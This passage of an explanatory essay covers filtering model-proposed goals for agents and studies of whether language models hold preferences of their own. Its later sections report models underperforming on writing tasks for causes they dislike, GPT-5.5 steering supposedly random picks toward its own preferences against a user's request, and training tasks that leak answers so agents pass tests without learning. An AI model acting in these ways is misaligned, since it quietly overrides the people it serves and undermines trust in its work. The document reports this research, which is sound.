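where α sets how much the validator counts. With α = 0, the filter does nothing. With α = 1 and a calibrated validator, the result is the generator's own distribution restricted to worthwhile goals, since P(g)·V(g) is then the probability that the model proposes g and that g is worthwhile. A larger α favours goals with high scores more strongly. A plain yes/no filter is the case in which V(g) is either 1 or 0.

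Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use this formula for steps of reasoning, but it applies equally to goals. Here it is for three household goals, with invented numbers:

| | Book on the shelf | Candle on the radiator | Fuse in the tool drawer | Suggestions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(g) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| V(g) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| Result with α = 1 | 90.9% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 53% |
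| Result with α = 5 | 97.1% | almost 0 | 2.9% | 20% |
| Result with α = 20 | 85.1% | almost 0 | 14.9% | 0.8% |

For α = 1, the products are 0.48, 0.039 and 0.009. They add up to 0.528, and dividing each product by this total gives the percentages. The total is also the share of suggestions that the program keeps if it accepts each one with probability V(g)^α.

As α rises, the candle quickly disappears, but the fuse remains rare even though the validator gives it the highest score. Making the fuse as common as the book would require an α of about 35. At that value, the program would discard nearly everything, and the outcome would depend entirely on the difference between scores of 0.8 and 0.9, which could be an error by the validator.

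Fadeeva and colleagues found that relying too much on the validator lowers accuracy. They had a small model solve problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and filtered each step of its reasoning by two scores, one for whether the step was correct and one for whether the solution was likely to succeed. Average accuracy was 59.5% with α = 1, 63.1% with α = 10 and 62.5% with α = 20. A search that always kept the steps with the highest correctness scores reached 46.0%, less than the 47.9% for a single unfiltered answer. Adding the other score to this search raised accuracy to 53.6%, still well below the filters that kept some randomness.

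The program allowed five proposals per step, and strong filtering also often rejected all five. This happened in about 46% of steps with α = 1 and in up to 71% with stronger settings. The program then had to pick one of the rejected proposals.

### Missing goals stay missing

If P(g) is 0, then P*(g) is 0 for every value of α. A goal with a small P(g) has much the same problem in practice, because the program can only weigh goals it has received. If each suggestion has a 1% chance of being the fuse, there is a 61% chance that 50 suggestions won't include it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61).

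A filter therefore can't raise coverage and usually lowers it. If n suggestions cover a share C(n) of the worthwhile goals and the filter recognises a share r of them, then

coverage after filtering = C(n) × r

In the earlier example of a game with 100 worthwhile goals, 100 suggestions covered 19%. A filter with the best recognition rate from Housekeep, 87.5%, would reduce this to 17%. No filter could have given Codex's agent the wood pickaxe. KnowNo's fifth option partly solves this by letting the model indicate that the right answer is missing, but a person then has to supply the answer.

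A yes/no filter can raise the share of good goals among those it keeps. About 65% of Codex's suggestions in Crafter were good. If a filter had accepted 85.7% of the good ones and rejected 93.8% of the bad, as in Housekeep's first task, the share would have risen to 96%. The same error rates gave only 42% on a full list of household placements, of which 5% were correct. The share would be higher in Crafter because most of the generator's suggestions were already good before filtering.

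That estimate is probably too optimistic. Housekeep's list consisted mostly of absurd pairings, which are easier to reject than suggestions plausible enough for the model to write. If the filter rejected only 20% of the bad suggestions, the share of good ones would rise from 65% to just 66%, and 14% of the good ones would be lost. A filter helps only if good proposals pass it more often than bad ones do, which requires it to catch mistakes that the generator missed. The generator-validator gap suggests that it may be able to, since a model does reject some of what it writes.

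### Agents that filter their own tasks

Since 2025, many developers have trained agents on tasks written by language models, usually after filtering the tasks. Several use checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent writes each task together with code that tests whether a solution is correct, and automatic checks remove tasks that are impossible or trivial. *AgentEvolver* (2025) discards new tasks that resemble old ones in wording or meaning, then attempts the rest to see whether they are possible.

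*Meta-Task* (2026) measures what a language model's judgement adds to such checks. Its system creates tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer, and records agents solving them. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B once on 5,004 records that had passed automatic tests, and once on only the 3,221 of these that a language model had also approved. Training on the smaller set gave a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher. Many of the rejected records came from tasks that gave away the answer, for example in a code comment. An agent can solve such a task and pass every test without learning much, so running the solution would not reveal the problem.

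The improvement is modest, and the judge filtered records of finished attempts, so this is only indirect evidence about filtering goals before an agent pursues them. But *Arctic-SWE* (2026) also reports that a judge found faults that automatic checks had missed. Every task in a collection of programming tasks had tests that failed before the correct repair and passed after it, yet a language model with access to extra information rejected 30% of the tasks as too loose.

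The judge doesn't have to be a different model, as long as it has other evidence. *Interlock* (2026) compares two judges based on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. One reads a description of the files before and after an agent's attempt, while the other can also open the files and run its own tests. Each selected training examples from the same pool. The examples chosen by the judge that ran tests produced a better agent on all four measures, although that judge wrote only 11% more text. A household robot's validator might also do better if it could look at the radiator instead of answering a question about radiators in general.

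An agent's own attempts at a task provide evidence that questioning can't. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) train a model to improve its earlier answers, and each answer becomes a possible new task. The program tries each task several times and more often picks those whose results vary most. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails. The program can therefore drop both kinds of task without asking the model to judge them. Like learning progress, though, variance doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning.

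## What do the answers show about what the model wants an agent to do?

A program can turn a model's answers into goals without anyone deciding what the answers mean. But it is natural to describe an accepted goal as something the model "wants" the agent to do, and that could mean three things:

- a prediction of what people in that situation do next
- a judgement of what would be appropriate
- a stable preference of the model's own

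A model could correctly report where people keep things without having any preference about where an agent puts them. Suppose a robot finds a phone charger on a bedroom floor. Most people would leave it there because they will need it again that night, but in a tidy house it would go in a drawer.

How an answer should change with the prompt depends on whether it is a prediction, a judgement or the model's own preference. If the prompt adds that the room belongs to a very untidy student, a prediction should change, but a judgement about where chargers belong should stay much the same. A preference of the model's own should also persist when the prompt gives the model a different role, and it should affect what the model does when it has a choice.

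### Two prompts, two questions

One of the two ELLM prompts combines a request for a judgement with a request for a prediction. In Crafter, Du and colleagues told Codex to suggest "the best actions", which is a request for a judgement, but ended the prompt with "What do you do?", which can be read as a request to predict the player's next move. In Housekeep, they began each question with "Should you store", which is only a request for a judgement. Even if they had used both methods in the same game, the answers could have differed because of the questions rather than the methods.

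A fair comparison would keep the question the same:

| | Open-ended generation | Yes/no acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What would most players do next? | Would most players chop the tree next? |
| Judgement | What should the player do next? | Should the player chop the tree next? |
| Own preference | What would you like the player to do next? | Would you like the player to chop the tree next? |

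Comparing answers across a row shows the effect of the method, and comparing down a column shows the effect of the question. The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a chat model may answer with whatever people expect a helpful assistant to like.

People chose the correct placements in the Housekeep benchmark, so a score of 85.7% shows that the model's answers agree with people's judgements. It doesn't show whether the model has preferences of its own, because a model without any could reach the same score.

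### What silence and "Yes" can express

In open-ended generation, the model may leave out a goal because it is a bad one or because other goals are more probable. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, but nobody asked it whether that was a bad idea. But a written answer can include conditions, such as putting the lantern on the shelf if there is room.

Yes/no acceptance gives a verdict on every candidate, including goals the model would hardly ever write. But it gives the same verdict to very different scores:

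| Log-odds | Rescaled probability of "Yes" | "Yes" answers expected in 100 samples | Verdict | Verdict if a rewording lowers the log-odds by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 52 or 53 | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | 0.993 | 99 | Accept | Accept |

At 0.1, the model is close to indifferent, and the acceptance rule turns that into a firm answer.

The score of 0.1 may also mean that the model's answer depends on a fact missing from the prompt. Suppose the model would give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 if the shelf were empty and 0.10 if it were full, but the prompt doesn't specify which. If the model treats the two as equally likely, the average is 0.525, the same as if it were nearly indifferent. A designer could test for this by adding the missing fact to the prompt. If the probability then changes sharply, the model was missing information.

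Log-odds measure how much more likely the model is to answer "Yes" than "No", not how much a goal matters. Putting a spoon in the drawer and turning off the gas could both score 5, so the scores can't show which goal the model would choose if the robot had time for only one.

A "Yes" can also depend on both a belief and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the owner wants the lantern on the shelf, but answers that the robot should put it there. Under the earlier rule for setting thresholds, that makes sense only if missing a good placement is more than 2.3 times as bad as making a wrong one. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues make this kind of inference on a larger scale. They ask a model for its probabilities and its decisions, then calculate how bad each kind of mistake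 would have to be to best explain the decisions.

### Choosing between two outcomes

To find out what a model would give up, researchers can make it choose between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the pairs that would be most informative.

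They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how much the model favours it. In their version, the utility of outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(0.5), or about 69%, of cases.

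Choices can fit this formula badly, for example if a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would form such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, compared with fewer than 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typos or changed the option labels.

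Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems of their own. As further evidence, they could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. They also found preferences that a developer is unlikely to have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, although they say the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

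However, consistent choices don't show whose preferences they reflect. In another experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same question as various politicians by putting "You are Joe Biden" or a similar sentence in front of it. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A model can therefore produce a plausible ranking for someone else, and its ranking without a name may be a prediction of how a typical person or assistant would choose. Some of the outcomes support this suspicion because they involve things a language model can't use, such as a kayak.

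Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that had only learned which life most people prefer would also do this. If 70% of people prefer one life, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks the popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

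### Indifference in a forced choice

A forced choice, like a yes/no question, has no option for indifference. When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as a sign of indifference. Averaging over both orders turns those answers into a 50–50 preference, which made the utilities fit much better.

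In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) instead gave models two more answers, "equal" and "it depends". They compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. The "stated" ranking came from 1,200 questions about which of two values should take priority, covering every ordered pair in five wordings. The "revealed" ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which models chose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

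They measured agreement by the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result depended heavily on where they allowed the neutral answers:

| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in questions about values | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

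When allowed to, models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the questions about values, and Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the ranking. The improvement in the middle row suggests that the remaining preferences were strong enough to carry over to the dilemmas, which is evidence for taking them seriously. In that condition, more capable models also tended to show better agreement (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models).

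The last row is harder to interpret. Many models chose a neutral answer in most dilemmas, which left few decisions to build a ranking from, so a correlation near zero could reflect too little data. The neutral answers were also always options C and D, so a preference for later letters, like the one GPT-3.5 showed in KnowNo, could have inflated their number. But the experiment does show that models drop many of their firm forced-choice answers when they have a neutral option. Adding "it depends" as a third answer for candidate goals would show a designer which questions need more detail about the situation.

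"Revealed" can be misleading, because the models only answered questions about hypothetical dilemmas. Papers also use the terms differently. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices stated preferences, while *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) treats the log-probabilities of a choice as a revealed preference and contrasts them with the percentages a model writes when asked how likely it is to choose each option.

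### Making an outcome better

A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after that outcome is improved. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, changing only one property, such as the severity of a recession. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks by people and GPT-5.5.

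The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. Each ladder therefore has seven win rates against each statement, and these should never fall as the outcome improves. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 would pass, but the series would fail if the fifth rate were 0.4, because that is lower than the fourth.

On average, 59.5% of the series passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. When directly comparing two steps of the same series, however, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently rank the versions, but their choices between a version and something else did not always follow that ranking.

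Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models' values are. But their test is very strict, because a series fails if the win rate drops at any step. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of lowering the win rate, only about 61% of series would pass. The general trend was usually right, since the closest series without reversals explained 93% of the variation on average. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a base model that the researchers scored by log-probability, which can register tiny dips that would not show up in 20 answers of "A" or "B".

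The highest score may be inflated for the opposite reason. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.1% of the time with reasoning on, but only 58% of its series showed a significant upward trend. A flat series also passes, for example when the outside statement wins every time.

Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest, but GLM-4.5's rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The failures look more like noise in close decisions than a complete lack of preferences. For an agent, that noise would matter most for goals near the acceptance threshold.

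### Evidence for a preference of the model's own

The evidence that the model has a preference of its own would be strongest if its ranking stayed the same across different wordings and both methods, and its actions matched that ranking. Researchers have tested each of these, but not all three on the same set of outcomes, and not on candidate goals for an agent.

The rankings in *Utility Engineering* survived superficial changes in wording, but deeper changes to a question can alter a model's choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal splits, but hiding the social context shifted their choices. The models could still be consistent, because a person may also share less when no one else seems to be involved. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured cultural values in 20 models across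 roles, topics and languages. The models kept their order relative to one another, but individual scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Comparisons between models may therefore be safer than statements about what any one model prefers.

Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is the closest result to a match between generation and forced choice, but fame could explain part of it, since a famous painting is both easy to name and a natural choice to save. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what they wrote about concrete situations and found a median rank correlation within a model of only 0.04. The generator-validator gap is another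 reason not to expect the two methods to agree closely.

Evidence from actions has to come from the language model itself. The agent in ELLM can't provide it, because that agent is a separate network that pursues whatever earns reward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to rank the models' preferences among policies and among lives saved in different groups. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

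They then told each model that it was in a competition to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Three other language models compared the results without seeing what the sponsor had promised:

| Comparison | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
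| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second row shows that the models could do better work, but a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do it. The preferences may still be real, because a conscientious translator would also work equally well for two acceptable sponsors, and a model may give little weight to a promise in a prompt. Harmful causes did lower the quality of the work, so what a sponsor would fund could affect it in extreme cases.

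Other actions follow stated preferences more closely. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 should have picked each activity about equally often, but the correlation between its ratings and its picks was 0.82. When it could read a clock for a random number, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

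This is stronger evidence than another questionnaire, because the user had asked the model to ignore its preferences. But GPT-5.5 may have been choosing what it judged best for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of what would be good for the user, and these usually explained the picks less well than the model's stated preferences did. But the two sets of ratings were so similar that the researchers couldn't rule out that explanation.

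In an exploratory test, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may be more likely to affect behaviour when an action directly selects or causes an outcome than when the outcome is a reward for good work. Choosing goals for an agent is closer to selecting an outcome directly, so the null result for writing tasks shouldn't reassure a designer much.

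A designer who only needs sensible goals can treat the answers as judgements and check them against people's labels, as in Housekeep. The agent receives the same rewards whether or not the model has preferences of its own. If a model consistently accepted goals that help one group and rejected the same goals for another, the agent would learn that bias even if it came only from the model's training data.
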